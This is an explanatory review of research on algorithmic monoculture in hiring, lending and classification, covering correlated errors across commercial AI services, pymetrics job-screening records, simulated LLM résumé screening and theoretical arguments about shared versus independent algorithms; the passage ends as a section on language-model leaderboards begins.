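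The models were noticeably similar, but they rarely all excluded the same person. Rewording the prompt also changed a single model's predictions to a limited extent, so two employers who use the same language model with different prompts will not always reject the same people.

The study covers many more models than the 2022 experiments but provides weaker evidence about causes. Gorecki and Hardt compared existing models and could not change their training data, so their results show how similar the models are but not which shared component is responsible. The prompt variations are the exception, because they change only the instructions given to the same model.

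Complete exclusion also becomes less likely as a test includes more models, so its rarity is less reassuring for real applicants, who may encounter only a few. Someone rejected by 45 of 50 models is not completely excluded, but if that person applies to three employers that each use a different model, picked at random from the 50, the chance of three rejections is 72 percent.

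## Are the same people rejected everywhere in deployed systems?

Outsiders can use records of how several systems handled the same cases to find out whether those systems fail the same people, even without knowing how companies built them. Such records exist for commercial prediction services and for one large vendor of hiring software.

### Commercial prediction services

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, by Connor Toups and co-authors, uses data from an audit called HAPI. Each year from 2020 to 2022, the auditors sent the same test data to services that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Baidu and Face++ sell to software developers. The services identified emotions in photographs of faces, recognized spoken commands, or judged whether a review was positive. Across eleven datasets with known answers, the study compares three competing services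 for each task and counts every wrong answer as a failure.

On all eleven datasets, the three services failed together more often than the independence baseline predicts. The table gives five of them.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, expected | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW (emotions in faces) | 27%, 35%, 38% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
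| IMDB (film reviews) | 14%, 22%, 48% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| WAIMAI (food delivery reviews) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| AMNIST (spoken digits) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% |

The AMNIST row has by far the highest homogenization ratio, around 200, but that is mostly because the services were so accurate. Only about 60 of its 30,000 recordings were misclassified by all three.

WAIMAI is a better guide to what a customer would experience. The best service misread 11 percent of the reviews. If the services' errors were independent, the other two would both have misread about 3 percent of those reviews, but they both misread 59 percent. Switching to a competitor after an error therefore helps much less than the competitor's error rate suggests.

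As the services improved, they mostly fixed errors on cases that a competitor already handled correctly, rather than on cases that every service got wrong. Toups and co-authors examined every instance in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, 27 percent of the errors that the service could have fixed were shared by both competitors, but only 10 percent of the errors it did fix were.

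Amazon's service cut its error rate on WAIMAI by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. It correctly classified about 670 reviews that it had previously gotten wrong, including 78 that Baidu and Google had both misclassified. But it also began to misclassify 78 other reviews that both competitors already had wrong, so the number of reviews that all three services misclassified did not change.

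Some of this is to be expected if certain cases are hard, since an improving service will tend to fix the easier ones first. Toups and co-authors tested this explanation with face photographs that ten people had each labeled. The services failed together more often on photographs the labelers disagreed about, so difficulty does matter. But joint failures also exceeded the baseline on photographs that all ten had labeled the same way. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of all cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average.

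Human experts also tend to fail on the same cases. The researchers reanalyzed 656 photographs of skin lesions that two machine learning models and two dermatologists had each classified as benign or malignant. Biopsies provided the correct diagnoses. Both pairs had more homogeneous outcomes than chance predicts, and the dermatologists' outcomes were more homogeneous than the models'. Only the models showed a racial difference. Their joint failure rate was 8.2 percentage points above the baseline on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it on the lightest.

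These datasets contain reviews, recordings and photographs, and nobody knows how many customers resemble the cases every service got wrong. Toups says in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that the team did not know exactly where companies deploy the services or who eventually uses them.

### Four million job applications

Hiring records provide more direct evidence because they show what happened to real job applicants. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues obtained the vendor pymetrics' records for December 2018 to December 2022. They cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information before publication, but it could not veto their findings.

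The vendor designed its online games to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. One game, which involves popping balloons, measures how willing the player is to take risks. Software converts the applicant's play into a long list of numbers, called gameplay features, and a model turns these into a score between 0 and 1. In the study, a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend" and a lower score as "do not recommend".

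Each client's model learns to distinguish that client's employees from a general pool of players, which is the same for every client. If employees at large companies tend to play the games differently from the pool, whatever their job, models for different positions could favor the same style of play.

On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at those the model had not recommended. The assumption is reasonable, but the data do not include employers' final decisions.

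Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, compared with 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected half of its applicants, which is more than the average position did, those figures would have been 6 percent and 0.1 percent. The paper's own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the share of people who got no recommendation was significantly above that baseline for every number of applications.

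The finding for ten applications is based on only 522 people, because about 84 percent of applicants applied only once. About 21 of the 522 (4 percent) were rejected every time, which is still far more than the 0.1 percent, or fewer than one person, expected by chance. The group that made four applications is much larger, with 35,712 people, of whom about 3,600 were rejected every time.

Identical models explain only part of the excess, because very few applicants were scored by the same model at two employers. But the rates count positions rather than employers. The vendor had 555 models for its 1,746 positions, so someone who applied for two jobs at one company may sometimes have received the same score twice.

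### Racial disparities by position

The study also tested whether the models disadvantaged some racial groups. US regulators look for "adverse impact", which they usually judge by the four-fifths rule. A position fails if a group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the rate for the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant.

Taken together, the models passed, recommending 58.3 percent of applications from White applicants and 52.5 percent of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Earlier research by pymetrics had also found no problem in the aggregate figures. But the federal guidelines apply to each job separately, and pooling jobs can hide a disparity. Study coauthor Sarah Bana, interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, gives the example of a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average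 looks balanced.

When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6 percent), and on Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.3 percent). These positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-selected group in each of these positions, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants.

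The applicants never gave the models their names or race. Bana guesses that some gameplay features act as proxies for race. She also suspects that the employees who served as examples were not diverse, though the researchers could not observe this. The true number of affected applications may be higher, because about 60 percent of applicants did not report their race and the analysis leaves out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did.

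These disparities are serious, but they are weaker evidence of homogenization than the systemic rejections, because a group can face discrimination at many positions without its members being rejected from all of them. Nearly nine in ten of the positions tested showed no adverse impact on Black applicants by this standard, and about 69 percent of Black applicants did not apply to any position with adverse impact.

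### What if everyone applied more widely?

Some people may have been rejected everywhere because they chose unsuitable jobs. To test this, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 applicants and had pymetrics score them with 495 of its models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. Pymetrics could score only 939 of them because its infrastructure had changed.

No one was rejected by all 495 models. The least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them, or about 11 percent. But people usually apply for far fewer than 495 jobs, so this applicant could still be rejected everywhere they applied. If they applied to ten positions with different models, picked at random from the 495, the chance of ten rejections would be about one in three. With 25 positions, the chance of being rejected from all of them would be about 6 percent.

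Bommasani and colleagues also simulated a more realistic search. They widened the set of positions open to each applicant by adding every model that had assessed someone who shared a model with that applicant. This raised the average number of models available to an applicant from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set and counted how often all of them rejected the person. This systemic rejection rate first fell below 0.1 percent at 25 models, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' rejections had been independent.

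The simulation rules out two possible explanations for the excess rejections in the real data. Applicants did not choose the positions, so poor choices within their set cannot explain the excess. Each draw used different models, so repeated scores from one model cannot explain it either, unless the vendor's records list the same model under several names.

### Shared records or shared models

One possible cause is the reuse of stored gameplay records. If someone was tired or distracted when they played, the same poor performance is used in every application they make over the next 330 days, so even models with very little in common would tend to reject them.

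A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 4 percent of applicants play so badly that every model rejects them, and that each model independently rejects half of everyone else. Then 10 percent of people with four applications and 4 percent of people with ten would be rejected everywhere. These match the published figures, even though the models' decisions are independent except on the very worst performances. The example can't be literally right, because every applicant in the simulation got at least 52 recommendations. But a bad session could have a similar effect if it lowered a person's chances with every model without ruling them out.

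The simulation scored each person's stored results, so it can't show whether repeated rejections come from those results or from the models. A better test would have the same people play the games twice. If people whom most models rejected the first time often did well the second time, the stored results would largely explain the rejections. The 330-day limit creates something close to this test, since people who apply again after it expires have to replay the games, although they may have changed in the meantime.

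The remedy depends on why the same people are rejected. If the stored record is the main cause, pymetrics could let people replay the games sooner. If the models have learned the same preferences, replaying would do little, and employers would need models that differ more. The researchers had no way to check a third possibility, that some applicants really were less suited to most of the jobs. Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence.

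### The comparison with ordinary hiring

The paper's main argument that monoculture is responsible comes from comparing the pymetrics data with a different dataset. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. About 24 percent led an employer to get in touch within 30 days. Bommasani and colleagues regrouped these applications into "applicants" and found that systemic rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. Of the 318 applicants with four applications, 28.9 percent heard from no employer, against an expected 33.3 percent. For the 124 with ten, the figures were 3.2 percent and 6.4 percent. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralized algorithmic screening.

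Kline and his co-authors designed their experiment to measure discrimination, however, so they removed or randomized most of the other differences that would lead employers to agree about an applicant. Every fictitious applicant had two or three previous jobs with relevant experience, and software assigned the other details at random. Where an employer required a personality test or another assessment, the researchers made sure the applicant passed, so nobody in the experiment could fail the kind of screening that pymetrics sells.

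The "applicants" are also composites of several résumés. No résumé went unchanged to a series of companies, so Bommasani and colleagues counted applications as coming from one applicant if they matched on name, race, gender, being over 40, having an associate degree, and a few details such as club membership and pronouns. The same "applicant" could have a different work history, school and address at each company, whereas a real person with a weak work history would have it on every application.

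The traits that did stay the same had small effects. On average, employers contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0 percent of those with distinctively Black names. If all ten companies on an applicant's list discriminated to this extent, the share of applicants ignored by all ten would rise only from 6.39 to 6.44 percent, a difference too small to detect among 124 applicants. The comparison would therefore have shown near-independence even if every employer had this same racial bias.

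The experiment also doesn't isolate human judgment. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the companies probably used screening algorithms, most likely from different vendors. The data do show that large employers respond almost independently to applicants who are about equally good on paper. We still don't know whether recruiters working separately would reject the same real applicants as often as the pymetrics models did. The dermatologists, who did judge identical cases, were more homogeneous than the models.

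The pymetrics study is good evidence that one vendor's models often reject the same people, but much weaker evidence that they do so more often than human recruiters would. A fair comparison would give recruiters at several companies the same real applications that the models scored, and no one has done this yet.

### A simulated labor market

Employers can also screen résumés with general-purpose language models. Kim and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether choosing models from different developers would prevent systemic rejection, using 60 résumés, 30 job descriptions and 20 language models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. In each simulated market, all firms were hiring for the same job description. Each used a language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter.

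If 20 firms each interview a quarter of applicants and all use the same model, they interview the same people, and the other 75 percent get no interviews. If the firms instead each rank applicants at random, only 0.3 percent should get none (0.75²⁰). When 20 firms each picked a language model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, which is roughly the share expected if only five or six firms were hiring and each ranked applicants at random.

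Restricting the firms to models from one company, or to each company's most recent model, made exclusion somewhat more common, but much less than having every firm use the same model did. Most of the reduction in exclusion came from using different models, even ones from the same developer.

Kim and colleagues note that some of the résumés may have been poor fits, so the 20 percent figure does not measure unfair exclusion. Random ranking is an extreme benchmark because it ignores the résumé, while competent recruiters filling the same job would agree about some applicants. The firms were also very selective. Gorecki and Hardt found that their 50 language models rarely all excluded the same person, but joint rejection is much more likely when each firm turns away three quarters of its applicants.

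Interviews don't always lead to jobs, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves no more people unemployed. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation in which 30 firms with one job each competed for the 60 applicants. Each applicant ranked the firms, and firms that were turned down moved on to their next choice. Thirty people went without a job under every arrangement, but those who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favored applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

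Applying widely also helped less when all the firms used the same language model. People who applied to all 30 firms were then about twice as likely to get a job as people who applied to only one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

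## Is one shared algorithm worse than many different ones?

In the labor market that Kim and colleagues simulated, a shared model helped some applicants and hurt others, so the simulation doesn't show whether sharing is worse overall. Theoretical work splits this into two questions. The first is whether firms that share an algorithm hire worse people. In theory they mostly do, provided independent evaluations would be about as accurate as the shared one. The second is whether sharing shuts more people out, which depends largely on whether the number of places is fixed.

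### Two firms and three candidates

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that firms can make worse hires after they adopt a more accurate algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own independent human evaluator or a vendor's shared ranking, which is more accurate. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

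Suppose there are three candidates, worth 20, 10 and 0 to a firm. The Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, has a single accuracy number. If that number is 2, the correct ranking is twice as likely as a ranking with one pair of candidates in the wrong order, and four times as likely as one with two such pairs. In this example, each human evaluator has an accuracy of 2 and the shared algorithm has an accuracy of 2.2. An evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

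| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 12.41 | 12.27 |
| The shared algorithm | 12.82 | 12.39 |

In both columns, the firm does better with the shared algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt it and get hires worth 12.39 on average, less than the 12.41 they would have had if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower because each driver has a reason to use it.

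Two firms that share a ranking hire the top two people on it, so they both miss the best candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 12.4 percent of the time. With separate evaluators, the second firm makes its own ranking of the remaining candidates, and the best candidate goes unhired 11.6 percent of the time. For the same reason, a committee with two jobs to fill may do better to meet again and make a new ranking for the second job than to hire the second person on its original list.

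The loss in this example is only 0.2 percent, and it occurs only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 2.14 and 2.22. If the algorithm is more accurate than that, both firms gain from sharing it, and if it is less accurate, they don't both want it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on a ranking must be better, on average, than the second person on it. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a weaker rival leaves better candidates behind.

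The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models of error may not. In the well-known Plackett-Luce model, sharing a ranking has no effect beyond that of the ranking's accuracy. With 15 candidates and extreme errors that are more common than under a bell curve, the firm hiring second could even do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

Kleinberg and Raghavan reported mostly small losses. In an example with three candidates and bell-curve errors, the firms lost about 4 percent. With three firms and four candidates whose values ranged from 0 to 1, the average hire was worth about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They left open how large the loss could be in general.

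*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), by Robert Kleinberg, Erald Sinanaj and Éva Tardos, answers that question for any number of firms and any number of sources of advice. (The Kleinberg of the 2021 paper is Jon Kleinberg.) When every firm chooses the source that serves it best, the total value of the hires is at least half the highest achievable total. Losing half would be a large loss, but that is a worst case, and Hedden and Raghavan note that the loss can be much smaller outside unusual cases.

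The bound depends on an assumption about the rankings, and without that assumption there is no limit on the loss. The bound also assumes that firms can look for other advice, which they may not be able to do if only one vendor is practical. Because the bound concerns the total quality of hires, it doesn't guarantee anything to an individual applicant.

### Many firms and many applicants

Two firms can correct only a few of each other's mistakes, but *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a market with many firms and more applicants than jobs. Every firm wants the applicants with the highest true value but sees only a score, which is the true value plus random noise. Under monoculture, all firms use the same score for each applicant, while under polyculture, each firm's score has its own independent noise. Firms make offers to everyone above a cutoff, applicants accept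 the offer they like best, and the cutoff settles at the level that exactly fills the jobs.

Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one firm to score them above the cutoff, so their highest score decides whether they get a job. The highest of many scores can be a very accurate measure of an applicant's true value. Suppose two applicants have true values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the noise in each score is equally likely to be anything between −0.5 and 0.5. On a single score, the weaker applicant scores higher 32 percent of the time. With 25 firms, the weaker applicant's best score beats the stronger applicant's best score only about once in 600 times. Nearly everyone gets close to the maximum amount of good luck from at least one firm, so the difference between their best scores comes mostly from their true values.

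As the number of firms grows, polyculture therefore fills almost all the jobs with the best applicants, even though the firms don't share information. Adding firms doesn't improve hiring under monoculture, because they all use the same score. With enough firms, polyculture leads to better hires even if the shared algorithm is much more accurate than any single firm's evaluation.

This result holds only when very large errors by firms are rare enough. Specifically, the noise must have a lighter tail than an exponential distribution, as a bell curve does. A second paper by Peng and Garg, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), shows that the opposite happens with long-tailed noise. As the number of firms grows, every applicant becomes equally likely to get a job, whatever their ability.

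As a rough illustration, suppose each firm independently has a 1 percent chance of mistaking any given applicant for a star. With 200 firms, 87 percent of applicants would look like a star to at least one of them. If there are jobs for only half of the applicants, the hiring cutoff rises until almost the only way to get hired is through such a mistake. Polyculture would then be worse than any shared algorithm with some accuracy. How often real employers wildly overrate someone is an empirical question.

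Successful applicants benefit when firms share an algorithm, as in the simulation by Kim and colleagues. In Peng and Garg's model, where applicants' preferences are random, everyone hired under monoculture has an offer from every firm, so they get their first choice. Under polyculture, many people get offers only from firms they like less. Hedden and Raghavan add that applicants with several offers may be able to bargain for higher pay.

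Monoculture can make a strong applicant more likely to get their first choice but also more likely to end up with nothing, because one unlucky score counts against them everywhere they apply. A cautious applicant might prefer polyculture, while one willing to risk getting nothing might prefer monoculture.

Peng and Garg also found that extra applications raise an applicant's chance of getting a job only under polyculture, where each application is evaluated independently. Monoculture can therefore be fairer where applying is expensive. US college applications cost up to $100 each in 2022–23, and students who submitted 15 or more were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Unequal numbers of applications also harm firms or colleges under polyculture, because a weaker applicant with many applications can displace a stronger one with few.

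All of these results assume that firms want the same qualities. If one firm needs careful workers and another needs fast ones, a single score will serve at least one of them badly, and Peng and Garg expect monoculture to do worse in such a market.

### Pooling what the firms know

The models may exaggerate the advantage of polyculture, because they assume that firms make independent mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that mistakes are independent, whether people or algorithms make them. They cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Evidence from deployed systems and the simulation by Kim and colleagues also suggest that mistakes are not independent.

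Hedden and Raghavan's other objection is that a shared algorithm can draw on all the information the separate ones use. A vendor could average all the firms' scores for a candidate and give every firm the result. This is still a monoculture, because every firm uses the same ranking. Hedden and Raghavan call it an ensemble monoculture, and they simulated it alongside the other two arrangements.

Each simulation had 1,000 candidates, with true values drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in a single evaluation had a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version, firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, each firm had ten jobs, and candidates chose among their offers. The researchers scored the average quality of the people hired on a scale from 0, for the worst possible group, to 1, for the best. The ensemble monoculture scored highest in every case, with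 polyculture close behind and ordinary monoculture last by a somewhat larger margin.

The ranking makes sense given how much information each arrangement uses. With 25 firms, ordinary monoculture relies on one evaluation of each candidate, while the other two arrangements have 25. Averaging those 25 scores cuts the noise from 0.5 to 0.1, but under polyculture each firm acts only on its own score. Ordinary monoculture suffers in these simulations because it replaces many evaluations with one, which a shared algorithm doesn't have to do.

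It is less clear whether anyone would build the ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan admit that a vendor might have to reproduce each firm's personality tests, interviews and other sources, which could cost more than the extra accuracy is worth. They expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm can hire any good candidates it finds that the shared algorithm misses.

### The argument from exclusion

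Critics of monoculture are often less concerned with the average quality of hires than with the people whom every firm turns away. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, give the most developed moral argument, and it starts from the surprising claim that there is usually nothing wrong with a single arbitrary rejection. Their example is a manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces. By "arbitrary" they mean that a rule does a poor job of serving the employer's own aims. This is foolish, but employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own aims efficiently. (Rejecting someone because of race does wrong that person, but not because it is inefficient.)

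An arbitrary hiring rule becomes a moral problem when most companies use it. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a training dataset happened to be bad employees, so the model learns to reject Williams graduates. Rejected graduates can apply elsewhere if only one company uses the model, but they may lose access to a whole line of work if most companies use it. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even an accurate rule may not justify the exclusion, because the company benefits from the accuracy while the excluded person is harmed.

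Tests that only compare groups can miss this harm. Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of them qualified. One model finds all the qualified applicants except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. The models are equally accurate, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. But if every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview, although he would have if they had used the second.

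Creel has since developed the argument further in an unpublished manuscript. As Hedden and Raghavan describe it, the manuscript appeals to contractualism, the view that a social arrangement is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. On this argument, people shut out by a shared screening algorithm could reasonably reject it if firms could easily adopt an alternative that reduced the exclusion instead of just moving it to others. Creel's preferred alternative is for firms to add some randomness to their decisions.

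Jain and colleagues use the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks to examine the whole structure of opportunities. A bottleneck is a point that people must pass through to reach something they value. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and on how strictly it controls access. A medical license is a strict requirement, but someone who fails to get one can pursue other careers, whereas a résumé screener that most employers use affects many careers at once.

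Fishkin uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams about a society in which only warriors are well off. At 16, everyone takes a test of fighting ability. Even if the test is perfectly accurate and every child has had the same training, someone whose talents lie elsewhere cannot have a good life. Jain and colleagues conclude that a severe bottleneck is a problem even when the decisions are legitimate, and that society should first make the bottleneck less severe.

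Jain and colleagues value different algorithms only as a way to give different kinds of people a chance, so they don't object to shared algorithms in themselves. They imagine a society in which one algorithm controls all opportunity but gives 99 percent of people a good life, excluding a different 1 percent each year. This society is a complete monoculture, but almost everyone has access to opportunity. A hundred different algorithms would not help if they all favored the same few people.

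### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Peng and Garg had made the same point. Under monoculture, rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all, because the first firm's top candidate takes that job and the runner-up becomes the top candidate at the second firm.

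Their smallest example has candidates A, B and C and two firms with one job each. There are six ways to rank the candidates. If both firms use the same ranking, C goes jobless only when ranked last, which happens in 2 of the 6 rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. Firm 1 hires someone other than C in 24 of them, and in half of those, Firm 2 prefers the other remaining candidate to C. C therefore goes jobless in 12 of the 36 pairs, the same one-third chance as with a shared ranking.

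The equality for C depends on every order being equally likely, which means the rankings contain no information about the candidates. When the rankings do contain some information, the same number of people are left out, but who is left out changes. In the earlier example with candidates worth 20, 10 and 0, suppose the shared algorithm is no more accurate than a human evaluator. The best candidate then goes jobless 14.3 percent of the time under monoculture and 11.6 percent under polyculture. The best candidate's complaint about being excluded is therefore about accuracy, and an ensemble could address it as well as a polyculture could.

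In a fixed job market, then, Creel and Hellman can't object that a shared algorithm leaves more people unemployed, but they can still object that it leaves out the wrong people or gives one flawed rule too much power over a person's life. Creel also counts the loss of a human reader's attention as a loss of opportunity. Hedden and Raghavan respond by comparing this to a sports team that misses the playoffs, which still had a chance to win the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement, but they think it is usually worth little without a job at the end.

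### When places are not fixed

The reply is weaker when one person can succeed without taking someone else's place. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of the people who would repay a loan. All three reject the same 10 percent if they share a model, but only 0.1 percent are rejected by all three if their errors are independent. The lenders could approve the borrowers they wrongly rejected without turning anyone else away, as long as they can raise the money.

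Hedden and Raghavan think lending is more like hiring because, as a first approximation, lenders have a fixed amount to lend and a person can usually take out only one mortgage on a house. A fixed amount is plausible when credit is tight. At other times, a lender that finds more good borrowers can often raise more money, so shared errors can reduce the total number of loans.

Independent errors also let more people who will default get loans. If each lender wrongly approves 10 percent of these people, then 10 percent of them can get a loan when the lenders share a model, but 27 percent can when the lenders' errors are independent. The extra loans hurt the lenders and often the borrowers. Lenders that lost money this way would probably tighten their standards, which would cancel part of the gain for good borrowers.

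The case against shared errors is stronger for public benefits that everyone who qualifies is supposed to receive. If several agencies use the same faulty model to check eligibility, a family it misjudges can lose several kinds of support, and no other family receives that support instead. Many classification tasks also allow everyone to get a correct result. Diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for another, and a speech recognition service can understand every speaker. In these settings, a difference in the systemic failure rate reflects a real difference in the number of people harmed.

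Hedden and Raghavan accept that strict monoculture can exclude more people when the rewards aren't exclusive, as with film awards, where every jury could give its best-actor prize to the same person. They leave medicine and criminal justice for future work. Even the number of filled jobs can vary somewhat, because firms that all pursue the same few candidates may fail to hire anyone. Hedden told Zewe (2026), in *The effects of an "algorithmic monoculture" depend on the details*, that monoculture is hard to judge in the abstract because the domain and the algorithm's accuracy both matter.

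### Groups, chances and long-term unemployment

Even if the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture could distribute them worse. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that under polyculture, someone can go jobless without any algorithm ranking them near the bottom. If every firm has a different favorite, a person whom all of them rank second gets no job. So although one biased algorithm is more likely than 90 algorithms with the same bias, it doesn't follow that monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole racial group.

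Whether monoculture or polyculture is riskier for groups depends on the algorithms. If each algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, the people left without jobs under monoculture will all come from that group, while polyculture may spread the exclusion more widely. If no algorithm is that biased, monoculture can't exclude an entire group, but polyculture could do so by chance. Real systems probably fall between these extremes. The pymetrics models, for example, showed racial disparities at some positions but not most. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to detect in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many.

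Another version of the objection concerns each candidate's chance of getting a job. Under monoculture, the shared ranking determines who is hired, so that chance seems to be either 0 or 1. Under polyculture, it may also depend on which firm happens to hire first. The philosopher John Broome has argued that people with unequal claims to something should get unequal chances of receiving it, rather than the person with the strongest claim getting it for certain.

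Hedden and Raghavan aren't convinced that this applies to jobs, but they argue that even if it did, it wouldn't settle whether a shared algorithm is worse. If two candidates deserve chances of 90 and 10 percent, giving them 100 and 0 is closer to the ideal than giving them 50 and 50. A shared algorithm can also include randomness, while a polyculture of fixed algorithms with a fixed hiring order involves no randomness.

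Monoculture might also leave the same people unemployed year after year. That would be likely if the algorithm relied on traits that never change, but a good algorithm would account for new qualifications and recent work. Polyculture can also keep the same person unemployed, even when firms change their rankings. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C get the jobs again and B is still unemployed.

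If polyculture identifies the best candidates more accurately, it should keep choosing the same people for as long as they remain the best. So someone who prefers polyculture for its accuracy can't also assume that it will spread jobs more evenly over time. Monoculture could still harm people over a career. For instance, an applicant whose stored pymetrics results are poor can't improve them by working harder.

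Hedden and Raghavan treat this loss of control as a separate objection. They blame bad design rather than monoculture itself, since a shared algorithm could respond to education and effort. The opposite worry is that a single algorithm gives everyone one target to game. If all firms use the same score, a trick that raises it helps an applicant everywhere, whereas real improvement helps even when firms use different algorithms. But an applicant facing many algorithms might still choose one firm and learn to game its test. If firms shared an average of many scores, each trick would be less useful because it would affect only a small part of the total.

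### Learning about overlooked options

Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared algorithm may stop people from discovering its mistakes. If a hiring platform underrates a candidate, recruiters don't see that person, so the platform never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate. Recruiters working separately with less information might try the candidate by accident.

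They study this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model named after slot machines. In an example with two restaurants, one better than the other, each diner goes to whichever has the higher average rating so far, and only that restaurant gets a new rating. If the better restaurant has a few bad nights early on, everyone may abandon it for good. In a monoculture, each diner sees all the earlier ratings. In a polyculture, diners are split into groups and see only their own group's ratings, apart from a few initial ratings that everyone sees.

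Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to misidentify the better restaurant under monoculture. Suppose that, given the initial ratings, a single group has a 20 percent chance of settling permanently on the worse restaurant. Three separate groups will all do so only 0.8 percent of the time. In every other case, at least one group keeps visiting the better restaurant, and an observer with everyone's ratings will eventually identify it.

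However, only that observer benefits. Each of the three groups still has a 20 percent chance of getting stuck, so in the long run the average diner eats no better than under monoculture. Separate groups produce more useful knowledge, but someone has to combine it before people can act on it.

Firms have to do some exploring when they hire, because they can't all employ the same favorite candidate. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran another simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Each firm started with five observations of every candidate's performance. Under monoculture, all firms had the same five, while under polyculture, each had a different set. After every round, all the firms learned how every hired candidate had performed, which would rarely happen in reality.

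Polyculture led to better hires than ordinary monoculture and left society with a more accurate idea of who the best candidates were. An ensemble monoculture, which pooled all the firms' initial observations, led to the best hires and did about as well as polyculture at identifying the best candidates. Some of polyculture's advantage probably came from starting with more evidence. With ten firms, it had 50 initial observations of each candidate, compared with five under ordinary monoculture.

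Shared systems can also explore on purpose. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn sometimes show users results that their algorithms don't rate highest, to find out whether the ratings are wrong. One method gives a bonus to options with little data behind them. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Li, Raymond and Bergman that tested this method on interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. The algorithm with the bonus selected a more demographically diverse group of candidates than algorithms that ranked only by estimated quality, apparently because the estimates were less certain for candidates from minority backgrounds.

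## How often do language models from different developers make the same mistake?

Public leaderboards record how hundreds of language models answered the same questions, so researchers can compare the models' mistakes. Models from different developers choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. It is less clear how much of this agreement comes from flaws the models share and how much comes from faulty answer keys and hard questions.

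### Two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on HELM and 42 percent on Hugging Face. Models that picked wrong options at random would have matched 33 and 13 percent of the time.

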